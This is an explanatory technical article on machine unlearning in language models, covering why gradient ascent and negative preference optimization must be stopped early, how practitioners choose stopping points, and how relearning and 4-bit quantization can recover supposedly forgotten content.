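# Early stopping and utility limits in language model unlearning, and how deep the resulting edits go

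## Why gradient ascent and negative preference optimization have to be stopped

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on some of its data. A language model trained on text from the web can repeat a private person's details, reproduce passages of a copyrighted novel or help somebody troubleshoot work on a biological weapon. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also give people a right to have their data erased. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model briefly with a loss meant to remove the unwanted content.

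Two of the best-known losses for unlearning are gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO). Neither has a point at which training is finished. Training with either for long enough damages the model's other abilities, sometimes until it produces gibberish, so practitioners stop the run early or keep an earlier checkpoint. Researchers disagree about how this affects the result, particularly whether stopping early leaves the targeted content in the model, hidden but easy to recover.

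### What counts as forgetting

The forget set is the data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep its performance. The retrained reference is a model trained only on the retain set, and it is the standard for judging an unlearned model. Outside research, nobody has this reference, because unlearning is meant to avoid the retraining needed to build it.

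Benchmarks avoid this problem by working at a small scale. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used, contains 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, they appear in no pretraining corpus, and the model learns about them only through fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs. It must then forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10). Producing the retrained reference takes only one more fine-tuning run, with those authors left out.

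Utility is what the model can still do apart from the forgotten content. TOFU computes it as the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three each for the retain set, questions about real authors and questions about world facts, so utility falls close to zero if any one of them does. A forget metric scores how much forget-set content the model, as it stands, still produces or recognizes. TOFU's version, forget quality, first computes a ratio for each forget-set question by dividing the probability the model gives to some wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios with the distribution for the retrained reference, and the test's p-value is the score. A score above 0.05, the usual threshold, means the test found no significant difference between the two models.

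Forget quality is therefore highest at an intermediate amount of unlearning. A model that still gives the correct answers fails the test, and so does one that has been pushed so far that it outputs noise, because a model never trained on an author gives fluent, plausible, wrong answers about that author.

### Gradient ascent has no floor

Ordinary training raises the probability of the recorded answer. Gradient ascent uses the same loss with its sign turned round. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives to answer y after question x, and E for the average over the forget set. The quantity that training pushes down is

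L(GA) = E[ log p(y|x) ]

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that gradient ascent on the forget set follows a new trajectory, because the path that training took through a non-convex loss matters. This contradicts the original intuition that climbing the loss would roughly undo the descent by which the model learned the data.

The logarithm causes the problem. As an answer's probability p approaches zero, log p goes to minus infinity, so the loss can always go lower. Cutting p from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the loss by 4.6, and so does cutting it from one in ten billion to one in a trillion, although by then no user would ever see the answer.

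A loss can lack a floor and still slow down on the way. This one doesn't, and the reason lies in how a language model produces probabilities. The network gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For the recorded token with probability p, the slope of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). The slope of log p is that divided by p:

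(1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Under gradient ascent, the push on a token's logit is 0.02 when the model gives the token a probability of 98 percent, and 0.5 at 50 percent. Once the probability is close to zero, the push is nearly 1 and stays there. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p in the gradient, which it calls inverse confidence. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a linear classifier. When the classifier no longer predicts an example, the gradient is approximately the input vector, whose size does not shrink as unlearning proceeds, so each step can move the output by a constant amount until the run ends.

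The loss also doesn't specify where the probability removed from a token should go. A network can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of others, and Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, point out that raising the others distorts the whole distribution. Unlearning also changes weights that the model uses for every other task it performs.

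Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, but an unlearning loss can be designed with one. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model toward uncertainty about the next token and clamps the objective so that the gradient becomes exactly zero once the uncertainty reaches a set fraction of its maximum.

### NPO slows the descent

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO as a repair. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and kept only the half about the answer to avoid. Let r be the current probability of the forget-set answer divided by its probability in the original model, so that r = 1 at the start and falls as unlearning works. The loss is

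L(NPO) = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + r^β) ]

where β is a positive constant that the developer sets. To get the gradient, differentiate the logarithm and then r^β. The derivative of log(1 + r^β) is β·r^(β−1)/(1 + r^β) times the gradient of r, and since the gradient of r equals r times the gradient of log r, this comes to β·r^β/(1 + r^β) times the gradient of log r. The factor 2/β cancels the β. The original model is frozen, so the gradient of log r is simply the gradient of log p(y|x), which is the ascent gradient. What remains is

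gradient of L(NPO) = E[ w · gradient of log p(y|x) ], with w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each example. The weight depends on r, the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning. At the start, r = 1 and the weight is 1, so the first step is identical to ascent. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used for the related preference loss, the weight is about 0.54 when r has fallen to e^-10 and about 0.013 at e^-50. These ratios are so small because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 50-token answer, r = e^-10 means that each token has lost on average less than a fifth of its probability.

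An idealized calculation shows how much the weight w slows NPO relative to plain ascent. If plain ascent lowers the log-probability of an answer by one unit per step, and NPO takes the same step multiplied by w, adding up the steps gives the following.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight w at β = 0.1 | Steps under ascent | Steps under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
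| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget-set examples are few relative to the number of dimensions and nearly unrelated to one another. The constant β controls how strongly NPO slows this movement. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 whatever r is, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

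Although NPO slows the process, training on the forget term alone still has no setting of the model's parameters at which it would come to rest. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, but it reaches zero only in the limit where the answer's probability vanishes. The slowdown can also be smaller in practice than the table suggests. The TOFU experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, and when the weights of all examples fade together, this rescaling can restore part of the lost step size. The fading weights may also leave edits shallow, a question that belongs to the later debate over the training objective.

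### Catastrophic collapse

In the 2024 experiment that made negative preference optimization (NPO) well known, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 TOFU authors, then ran gradient ascent and NPO on Forget05 for ten epochs. Forget05 has 200 question-and-answer pairs, so with a batch size of 32 this is only about 60 updates. Under gradient ascent, utility soon dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly without reaching 0.05, then fell by orders of magnitude, while the model drifted rapidly from its starting point and began to write gibberish. They called this catastrophic collapse. The brief rise is what one would expect of a method that moves the model close to the retrained reference and then away from it.

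The drift was much slower under NPO. Forget quality rose to a plateau and stayed there for several epochs, and only the NPO variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on Forget05. On the smaller Forget01 task, gradient ascent peaked after the sixth update and then declined steeply. Zhang and colleagues remarked that gradient ascent often has to be stopped early, and that the right stopping point varies from case to case with no pattern they could discern.

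Later work supports this account of gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues followed about 60 updates on Forget05 and computed at each one how much the unlearning gradient raised the loss on other data. The damage to other data matched the effect on the forget set in size and timing, and was worst between updates 20 and 40. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) left gradient ascent out of their comparison of 14 methods because it does not converge. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss on retained data exploded within tens of steps, and utility at the checkpoint they tested was 0.000.

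NPO postpones collapse but does not rule it out, and later results are worse than those in the original paper. Zhou and colleagues also ran it on Forget05 for ten epochs and saw utility fall from 0.76 to 0.11. Wang and colleagues, who ran five epochs and added a term to protect the retain set, saw a fall from 0.63 to 0.53. Because the two set-ups differ in both length and protection, we cannot tell which mattered more. Zhou and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, so their baseline calls for some caution. But signs of the same failure appear elsewhere. When Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked an NPO-unlearned model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks, it produced a string of repeated tokens.

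The usual protection is a second loss term, computed on the retain set and weighted by a constant. One version is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, −E[log p(y|x)] averaged over retain-set pairs, which keeps the recorded answers probable. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current models' next-token probabilities, averaged over retain-set text, which preserves the entire distribution rather than just the probability of the recorded token. Wang and colleagues found the KL term the stronger of the two when paired with NPO. Such terms help a great deal, though unevenly. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and the Harry Potter books, Zhou and colleagues measured how well the model still answered retain-set questions. With no retain term, ascent and NPO both scored zero on both tasks. With cross-entropy added, NPO kept 42 of an original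 55 points on the news and 11 of 69 on the books, while ascent kept 6 and 4. Ascent's small gain is unsurprising, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero while the ascent term has no lower limit, so the total loss can keep falling however much retain-set performance worsens. In Maini and colleagues' first tests, models began to write gibberish after two epochs even with access to retain data. For NPO on Forget10, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while the facts changed. At a weight of 5, forget quality dropped again.

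### Depth is the cost of recovery

Forget quality and utility both describe a model at one moment, but anyone who holds the weights can keep training it. Relearning tests imitate this by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the forgotten content returns. The depth of an edit is how hard the content is to recover with a fixed relearning budget, which sets the number of examples, the number of steps and the method of updating the weights. If the content no longer appears in the outputs but returns after a little fine-tuning, the edit has only suppressed it.

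A toy model shows why scoring outputs cannot measure how deep an edit goes. Suppose each of 200 answers depends on its own stored association, multiplied by one switch that all 200 share. Setting the switch to zero removes every answer, and so does erasing the 200 associations one by one. The outputs are identical, so both models get the same score on any forget metric computed from them. If each model is then fine-tuned on 20 of the answers, the first model's switch turns back on and the other 180 answers return too, while in the second model only the 20 return. Real networks have no such simple switch, but the example shows why a careful relearning test trains on one part of the forget set and scores the rest.

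*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) formalizes the same idea by defining a delay, the extra training needed to relearn the forgotten data. It derives an upper bound on this delay that depends on the model's current loss on the forget set and on the condition number of the problem, which measures how hard the loss surface is to descend. A forget metric reflects only the current loss. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have, so the bound is more useful for understanding the concept than for predicting the actual delay.

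Scores taken just after unlearning can be a poor guide to how much a model will recover when it is fine-tuned on forget-set data. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 20 forget-set examples and then scored their answers to the remaining forget-set questions by overlap with the true text. Before this fine-tuning, NPO and RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, had almost the same average on four forget metrics, 0.296 and 0.279 (lower is better). Afterward, overlap was 0.348 for NPO and 0.471 for RMU. Two other methods had very different averages before fine-tuning, 0.024 and 0.533, but similar overlap afterward, 0.428 and 0.458. Some quantities computed from outputs, including a margin that Yin and colleagues propose, do track recovery across methods, but establishing this required relearning runs. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*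 (2026) reports a similar result for hazardous knowledge. After a modest amount of relearning, an RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions where blind guessing earns 25 percent.

A claim about how deep an edit goes has to state how much retraining was used to test it, and on what data, because the result depends on both. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested a small controlled model that had learned a secret and then been edited to stop producing it. Training on the secret itself brought its probability back above 90 percent in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. Fifty steps of training on related text that did not contain the secret left its probability below 0.3 percent, so that test alone would have made the edit look deep.

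A collapsed model can also appear to be deeply edited. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the model unlearned by plain gradient ascent scored 0.040 after relearning, far below every other unmodified method they attacked in the same way, but its utility was zero. A model that can no longer write a sentence will not recite the forgotten text after relearning on 20 examples, so low recovery is evidence of a deep edit only if utility has held.

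## How practitioners choose when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Practitioners must choose how long to run gradient ascent and NPO. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, note that there is no set heuristic for the number of ascent updates, so the method depends on measuring how much the model has forgotten. Their experiments on a 220-million-parameter translation model suggest why no single number would work. Unlearning examples unlike the rest of the training data took more steps but hardly affected translation quality, while unlearning ordinary examples damaged it quickly.

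Researchers mostly use one of four rules, which differ in what they observe.

| Rule | What it observes | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Forget threshold | Scores on the forget set | When the scores show enough forgetting |
| Utility limit | Retain-set or benchmark scores | When utility drops below the limit (or the finished model fails a check) |
| Fixed length | Both kinds of score, epoch by epoch | After a preset number of epochs, with a choice among checkpoints afterward |
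| Gradient conflict | The forget and retain gradients | When no small update can serve both aims |

### Forget thresholds

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make language models forget particular passages. They stopped when two scores showed that the model reproduced those passages no better than text it had never seen.

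Memorization accuracy (MA) is the share of tokens the model gets right when it sees the true text so far and outputs its most likely next token. For a passage of T tokens,

MA = (number of correctly predicted tokens) / (T − 1)

The divisor is T − 1 because the first token has nothing before it to predict it from. If each word counts as one token, the string "Her spare key is under the blue pot out back" has ten tokens and gives nine predictions, all of which a model that has memorized the string gets right. If the model gets only "key", "is" and "the" right after some gradient ascent, its memorization accuracy is 3/9, or 33.3 percent. The threshold for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model was 33.27 percent, so on this string alone the run would continue until the model missed one more word and scored 2/9, or 22.2 percent. The threshold is above zero because any competent model can guess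 words like "the" from context.

Extraction likelihood (EL) measures how much of the passage comes out when the model writes freely. The tester feeds the model the beginning of the passage, lets it continue, and computes the share of n-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the true remainder. Averaging over beginnings of different lengths gives

EL(n) = [ sum over t = 1 to T − n of OVERLAP(n) between the model's continuation and the true text from token t on ] / (T − n)

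Longer beginnings give an attacker more help, so the average covers both weak and strong attempts. Jang and colleagues set n to 10 and used passages of 200 tokens, which give 190 beginnings each. The ten-word string above is too short for this score, since T − n would be zero.

A passage counts as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy are both at or below the model's averages on unseen text. Jang and colleagues computed those averages by running each model on 10,000 passages from the validation part of the Pile, the corpus on which GPT-Neo was trained. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the extraction likelihood threshold was 5.68 percent. They unlearned 32 passages at a time and applied the test to the average scores of all 32. When unlearning stopped, extraction likelihood was 1.9 percent, far below its threshold, while memorization accuracy was 30.4 percent,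 only a little below its own, so memorization accuracy was probably the last to reach its threshold.

Jang and colleagues also tried a looser stopping point, ending the run once the passages were harder to extract from the model than from OPT, a family of models whose developers had removed duplicates from part of the training data. The two stopping points can be compared on the average score for four dialogue tasks.

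| GPT-Neo size | Stopping point | Epochs | MA at the stop | Dialogue score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Safer than OPT | 11.0 | 50.1% | 9.4 → 8.0 |
| 125 million | Like unseen text | 17.2 | 27.4% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | Safer than OPT | 8.0 | 62.2% | 11.5 → 11.6 |
| 1.3 billion | Like unseen text | 13.8 | 30.4% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | Safer than OPT | 5.4 | 66.0% | 11.5 → 12.5 |
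| 2.7 billion | Like unseen text | 10.8 | 31.0% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

With the stricter threshold, the smallest model lost nearly three quarters of its dialogue score. Practitioners who monitor only the forget set cannot see this loss, and even those who check some measures of utility could miss it. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine classification benchmarks fell only from 49.8 to 49.7 percent, while its dialogue score fell by a quarter.

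The rule also doesn't depend on what the model writes in place of the forgotten text. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced the second half of a list of a publisher's addresses in full when given the first half. After unlearning, it reproduced about 3 percent of the second half and instead wrote phrases such as "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great."

Forget thresholds remain in use partly because stopping every method at the same level of forgetting leaves only utility to compare. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) stopped runs of NPO and GradDiff (ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set) when memorization accuracy fell below a set level. NPO usually left the better model, but GradDiff did for some forget samples.

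*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by the computation they needed to unlearn successfully. GradDiff combined with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, did not produce enough forgetting in 20 epochs. Running longer or raising the learning rate did, but the model lost reasoning and dialogue ability. A stopping rule based only on a forget threshold would let such a run continue until it reached the threshold, however much of that ability the model lost.

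The exact stopping threshold matters less when the score moves past it quickly. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of the speech recognizer Whisper to stop transcribing one chosen speaker. They stopped unlearning when the word error rate on that speaker's recordings rose from about 11 percent to 75 percent, or after 30 epochs. They call the 75 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary but argue that nearby thresholds would pick much the same checkpoint, because the error rate jumps late in the run and usually crosses every reasonable threshold within a single step. Their method, OrthoGrad, ended at an average error rate of 96 percent across five speakers, well past the threshold.

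This may not hold for every method, or for language models. NegGrad+, which also combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, averaged 77 percent with a spread of 36 points. Since Shamsian and colleagues capped the rate at 100, some speakers must have ended well below 75. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the model met the looser and stricter stopping thresholds about six epochs apart, but those thresholds were much further apart than 70 and 75 percent are.

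What counts as a low enough score also varies. Shamsian and colleagues wanted the recognizer to fail on the chosen speaker, although a recognizer that had never heard that speaker would not fail. (The original model's error rate on its ordinary test set was also about 11 percent.) When they unlearned randomly chosen images from a classifier, they stopped once its accuracy on those images was at most half a percentage point above its accuracy on ordinary test images. Target bands like this come up again in the discussion of the retrained reference.

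### Utility limits

Other researchers end or reject a run when the model has lost too much utility. The largest drop they allow, called the disruption limit, varies widely. It was 25 percent on one benchmark in the competition described below and is 0.1 percent in some experiments in a later section.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) set the utility limit at the retrained reference's score. They measured utility by how closely the model's answers to retain-set questions matched the wording of the true answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. They stopped at the first epoch where the model scored below the reference, or kept the tenth checkpoint if it had not done so by then. Later work using the benchmark adopted the rule, including *SEPS* (2025), which applies it to both the news and the books task.

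The rule gives utility limited protection because it keeps the first checkpoint below the limit instead of the last one above it. It also checks utility only once per epoch. The news forget set has about 0.8 million tokens and each update processes 65,536, so an epoch is roughly 12 updates. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both stopped at epoch 1, the earliest point the rule allowed, on both tasks, and all four checkpoints had a utility of zero.

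The epochs Lee and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with their stated rule. On the books task, the original model scored 66.9 and the retrained reference 74.5, so the model was below the limit before unlearning began. Taken literally, the rule would end every run at epoch 1 unless the score first rose above 74.5. Yet they kept epoch 4 for NPO with a KL term on the retain set, and epoch 5 for ascent with the same term. On the news task, the original model started only 0.2 points above the limit, at 55.2 against 55.0. Yet three methods ran for all ten epochs and finished between 40 and 46. To comply with the rule, each would have had to score 55.0 or above for nine epochs and then lose about ten points or more in the last one. An unstated tolerance would explain the figures better.

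A utility limit can also work as a filter on finished models. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe an unlearning competition with entries from 24 teams. The teams submitted code, and the organizers ran it on forget and retain sets that they had kept private, so nobody could choose a checkpoint by looking at the final scores. The ranking averaged three numbers:

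- a combined score for forgetting the forget set and remembering the retain set
- a score for resisting membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a given text was in the training data
- accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, an entry counted only if its MMLU accuracy stayed above 0.371, which is 75 percent of the starting model's accuracy. The organizers wanted to exclude trivial solutions, such as gradient ascent, that ruin the model but still score well on the other two metrics. They set no limit for the 1-billion-parameter model, whose MMLU accuracy was close to chance before unlearning. Each team could submit up to five code files, and the leaderboard used the best one that finished in time and retained utility.

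The utility limit changed which team won. SHA256 scored higher overall than the winner, AILS-NTUA (0.711 against 0.706), but its model's MMLU accuracy was 0.275, close to the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 46 percent, probably because the final dataset was about twice the size of the public one and the method overfitted the extra data. The team concluded that larger models need fewer updates.

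The runner-up merged two models instead of choosing a single stopping point. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) explains that one model forgot too much and the other too little, and that the team hoped merging would balance them. The merged model did very well on the combined memory score, at 0.944, and kept its MMLU accuracy at 0.471, but it scored only 0.048 for resisting membership inference, where 1 means that an attacker does no better than chance. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the information remained in the model's parameters. However, the score penalizes deviations from chance in either direction, so it cannot by itself distinguish too little unlearning from too much. The ZJUKLAB team argue that neither membership inference nor word-overlap scores are enough to judge whether unlearning has succeeded.

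### Fixed runs and trajectory plots

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues ran each method for five epochs, using neither kind of limit. They plotted each epoch as a point, with utility on the horizontal axis and forget quality on the vertical. A good run would go straight up, gaining forget quality without losing utility. On Forget05 and Forget10, most runs went up and to the left, losing utility as they gained forget quality. On Forget01, the runs were nearly vertical but did not reach the 0.05 threshold, even when Maini and colleagues extended them to as many as ten epochs.

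Under GradDiff, and under a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then gradually recovered while forget quality decayed. The last epoch is therefore not reliably the best on either measure, and anyone looking at a plot of the two is tempted to pick an earlier checkpoint.

Researchers still need a rule for picking a point on the plot. Suppose three checkpoints have utilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, with forget qualities of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.40. None is better than another on both measures. If a researcher sets a forget threshold of 0.05 and keeps the most useful model above it, they will choose the second. If they instead set a utility limit of 0.58 and keep the model with the best forget quality among those that meet it, they will choose the first. The checkpoint search in ShadowBench, covered in the next section,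 also requires this choice. If a researcher searches many checkpoints and settings with the same test questions, some of the best result's advantage may be luck.

Keeping the final checkpoint of a fixed run avoids that search, but the same number of epochs can be too few for one forget set and too many for another. Jang and colleagues ran ten epochs of gradient ascent on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using eight passages at a time from different kinds of text. For legal opinions, extraction likelihood fell from 60.4 to 12.1 percent, still more than twice the threshold for forgetting, and average benchmark accuracy dropped by 1.1 points. For the background sections of patents, extraction likelihood fell to zero, but accuracy dropped by 4.5 points. The right number of epochs also depends on model size. The SemEval organizers ran their baseline methods for ten epochs with identical settings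 and found too much unlearning in the 7-billion-parameter model and too little in the 1-billion-parameter one.

Fixed-length runs are still common. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) runs every method for ten epochs on a reduced version of the MUSE news data and reports the resulting trade-offs. It draws no firm conclusions from them because MUSE's evaluation covers only a very small part of the sentences that the model is supposed to unlearn. Any stopping or selection rule that uses MUSE scores has the same problem, since a checkpoint could pass while the model still recites sentences that the evaluation doesn't cover.

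### Stopping when the gradients conflict

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a stopping rule from the updates themselves. Their algorithm, HAMU, computes two gradients at each step. One, g_f, is the direction in which the forget-set loss rises fastest, and the other, g_r, is the same for the retain set. The developer chooses Q, the smallest rise in forget-set loss that an update must achieve. A second quantity, R, caps the length of the update and in practice follows from the learning rate. If R is small, the change in either loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the update Δw. An update that achieves the required forgetting without raising the retain-set loss must therefore satisfy

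g_f · Δw ≥ Q,  g_r · Δw ≤ 0,  ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

Chen and colleagues assume that Q is at most R‖g_f‖, since otherwise no permitted update could produce enough forgetting even with the retain set ignored. They then prove that the three conditions have no solution exactly when

g_r · g_f > √( (‖g_r‖ ‖g_f‖)² − Q² ‖g_r‖² / R² )

HAMU stops when this inequality holds.

The inequality is easier to understand in terms of the angle θ between the gradients. When θ is below 90 degrees, moving along g_f also raises the retain-set loss. The best update that leaves the retain-set loss unchanged is at right angles to g_r, and with a length of R it raises the forget-set loss by R‖g_f‖ sin θ. If this increase is less than Q, no acceptable update exists. Dividing the inequality by ‖g_r‖‖g_f‖ and rearranging gives the same condition, sin θ < Q/(R‖g_f‖). With Chen and colleagues' default settings and both gradients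 at their maximum length of 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the run ends once the angle falls below 30 degrees. Requiring more forgetting per step increases this limiting angle and can end the run sooner.

HAMU's stopping rule doesn't depend on how much the model has already forgotten. If the forget and retain sets were identical, the angle between their gradients would be zero and HAMU would stop before its first update. Partial overlap makes unlearning harder in the same way. In tests with a Llama-2-7B model trained on a version of TOFU, the average dot product of the two gradients was about 50% larger when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set.

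Chen and colleagues demonstrated the stopping criterion on an image classifier. The dot product rose as unlearning continued, and HAMU stopped around when performance on the retain set began to decline. It stopped slightly late in one case, which they attribute to the linear approximation, and they suggest ending the run a little before the inequality holds. They switched the criterion off in some other experiments to show results for the hardest cases. The algorithm estimates both gradients from small batches, so the measured angle is noisy.

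### Recovery goes unmeasured

None of the four rules measures recovery. Forget thresholds, utility limits and points on a trajectory plot all use scores from the model as it stands, and these scores cannot distinguish the two models in the earlier switch example. Ramakrishna and colleagues added membership inference to the SemEval scoring because a model can retain information that it no longer reproduces, but this also tests the model without further training.

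HAMU comes somewhat closer, because it uses gradients as well as outputs. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forget set would start by moving against the forget-set gradient g_f, and a first step with learning rate η would lower the forget-set loss by about η‖g_f‖². HAMU already computes this gradient, so it could estimate the effect of that first step, but it uses the gradient to check whether forgetting can continue without harming the retain set. One step would also be a poor guide to a whole relearning run. Measuring relearning directly requires a relearning test on each candidate checkpoint, and a later section examines whether selecting checkpoints by their scores after relearning would lead to deeper edits.

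## The view that selection keeps the shallowest edit that passes

If stopping rules never measure recovery, they may favor edits that are easy to reverse. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Many different edits to a model pass the forget metric.
2. These edits differ in depth.
3. Deeper edits cost more utility.
4. Stopping rules keep the first edit that passes, or the passing edit that costs the least utility.
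5. The rules therefore keep a shallow edit.

The first two premises are easy to accept. In the relearning tests by Yin and colleagues described earlier, NPO and RMU had nearly the same forget scores, yet the RMU model recovered much more of the text. That result compares two methods, though, and the argument depends on similar differences among the checkpoints and settings a practitioner chooses from.

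The fourth premise fits some stopping rules better than others. Jang and colleagues ended a run as soon as the forget scores passed, which is what the premise describes. A utility limit instead lets the run continue until the damage reaches the limit, and HAMU stops without checking how much the model has forgotten.

### An invented example

Suppose a run saves five checkpoints. To pass, a checkpoint must have a forget score below 25 and a utility of at least 95. The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns show two possible outcomes of the same relearning test.

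| Checkpoint | Forget score | Utility | After relearning, outcome A | After relearning, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 38 | 98 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 24 | 96 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 22 | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| 5 | 21 | 70 | 20 | 55 |

The rule keeps checkpoint 3, the only one that meets both conditions. Its forget score is 24, but relearning raises it to 55, close to where the run began. In outcome A, checkpoint 4 would have had a relearned score of only 40, with utility six points lower. The practitioner cannot see this, because the forget score falls by only three points between checkpoints 3 and 5 while the relearned score falls by 35.

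In outcome B, checkpoints 4 and 5 lose 6 and 26 points of utility, and both still relearn to 55. Checkpoint 3 is just as shallow as before, but the stopping rule did not cause this, because the run never produced a deeper edit.

The argument therefore also requires that further training steps deepen the edit. Those who think the training objective sets the depth disagree, and expect further training to leave the depth unchanged. Later sections cover that objection and the direct evidence, including recovery from later checkpoints and activations that barely change after mild unlearning.

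A weaker version of the premise would also support this view. Practitioners choose a learning rate and a weight for the retain term as well as a stopping point, and some of the settings they reject might produce deeper edits even if longer runs do not. Most of the evidence below concerns this weaker version.

Relaxing the utility limit would not always help either. With a limit of 90 in outcome A, keeping the first passing checkpoint would still give checkpoint 3, whereas keeping the one with the lowest forget score within the limit would give checkpoint 4.

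### Recovery under 4-bit quantization

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Developers routinely quantize models to save memory. The process uses no forget-set data and usually no training, so it is a different test from relearning. If content comes back through rounding alone, it was still in the model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the designers of NPO, tested gradient ascent and NPO on both MUSE tasks in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They ran each method without a retain term, with a cross-entropy term on the retain set, and with a KL term. The versions with a retain term kept, on average, 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

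The table gives their results for the news articles. Recitation is the overlap between the model's continuation of an article and the true text, and utility is the score on retain-set questions, both out of 100.

| Model | Recitation, full precision → 4-bit | Utility, full precision → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 → 18.5 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
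| Ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ascent + cross-entropy | 0.0 → 25.0 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Ascent + KL | 14.1 → 33.8 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.3 → 33.2 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO + KL | 16.6 → 34.1 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

Three of the four models unlearned with a retain term recited almost as much at 4 bits as the original model did at 4 bits. Their utility rose too, because rounding also undid the damage unlearning had done to it. Two 4-bit methods that are more elaborate, using sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results. At 8 bits the models behaved almost as they did at full precision.

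The models trained without a retain term recovered less, as the argument predicts, but both had collapsed, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes gradient ascent's scores of zero misleading. The model trained with NPO alone is more informative. It had lost all its measured utility but still showed clear traces of the forget set. Its membership-inference score, which is zero when a model looks like the retrained reference, moved from 14.5 to −71.6, much of the way to the original model's −99.8, even though it recited less of the articles at 4 bits than the retrained reference did.

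### The rounding arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of about 0.00001 or less, while the peak learning rate in training Llama 3 8B was 0.0003. Retain terms reduce the changes further. If the changes are small compared with the gap between neighboring 4-bit values, most weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

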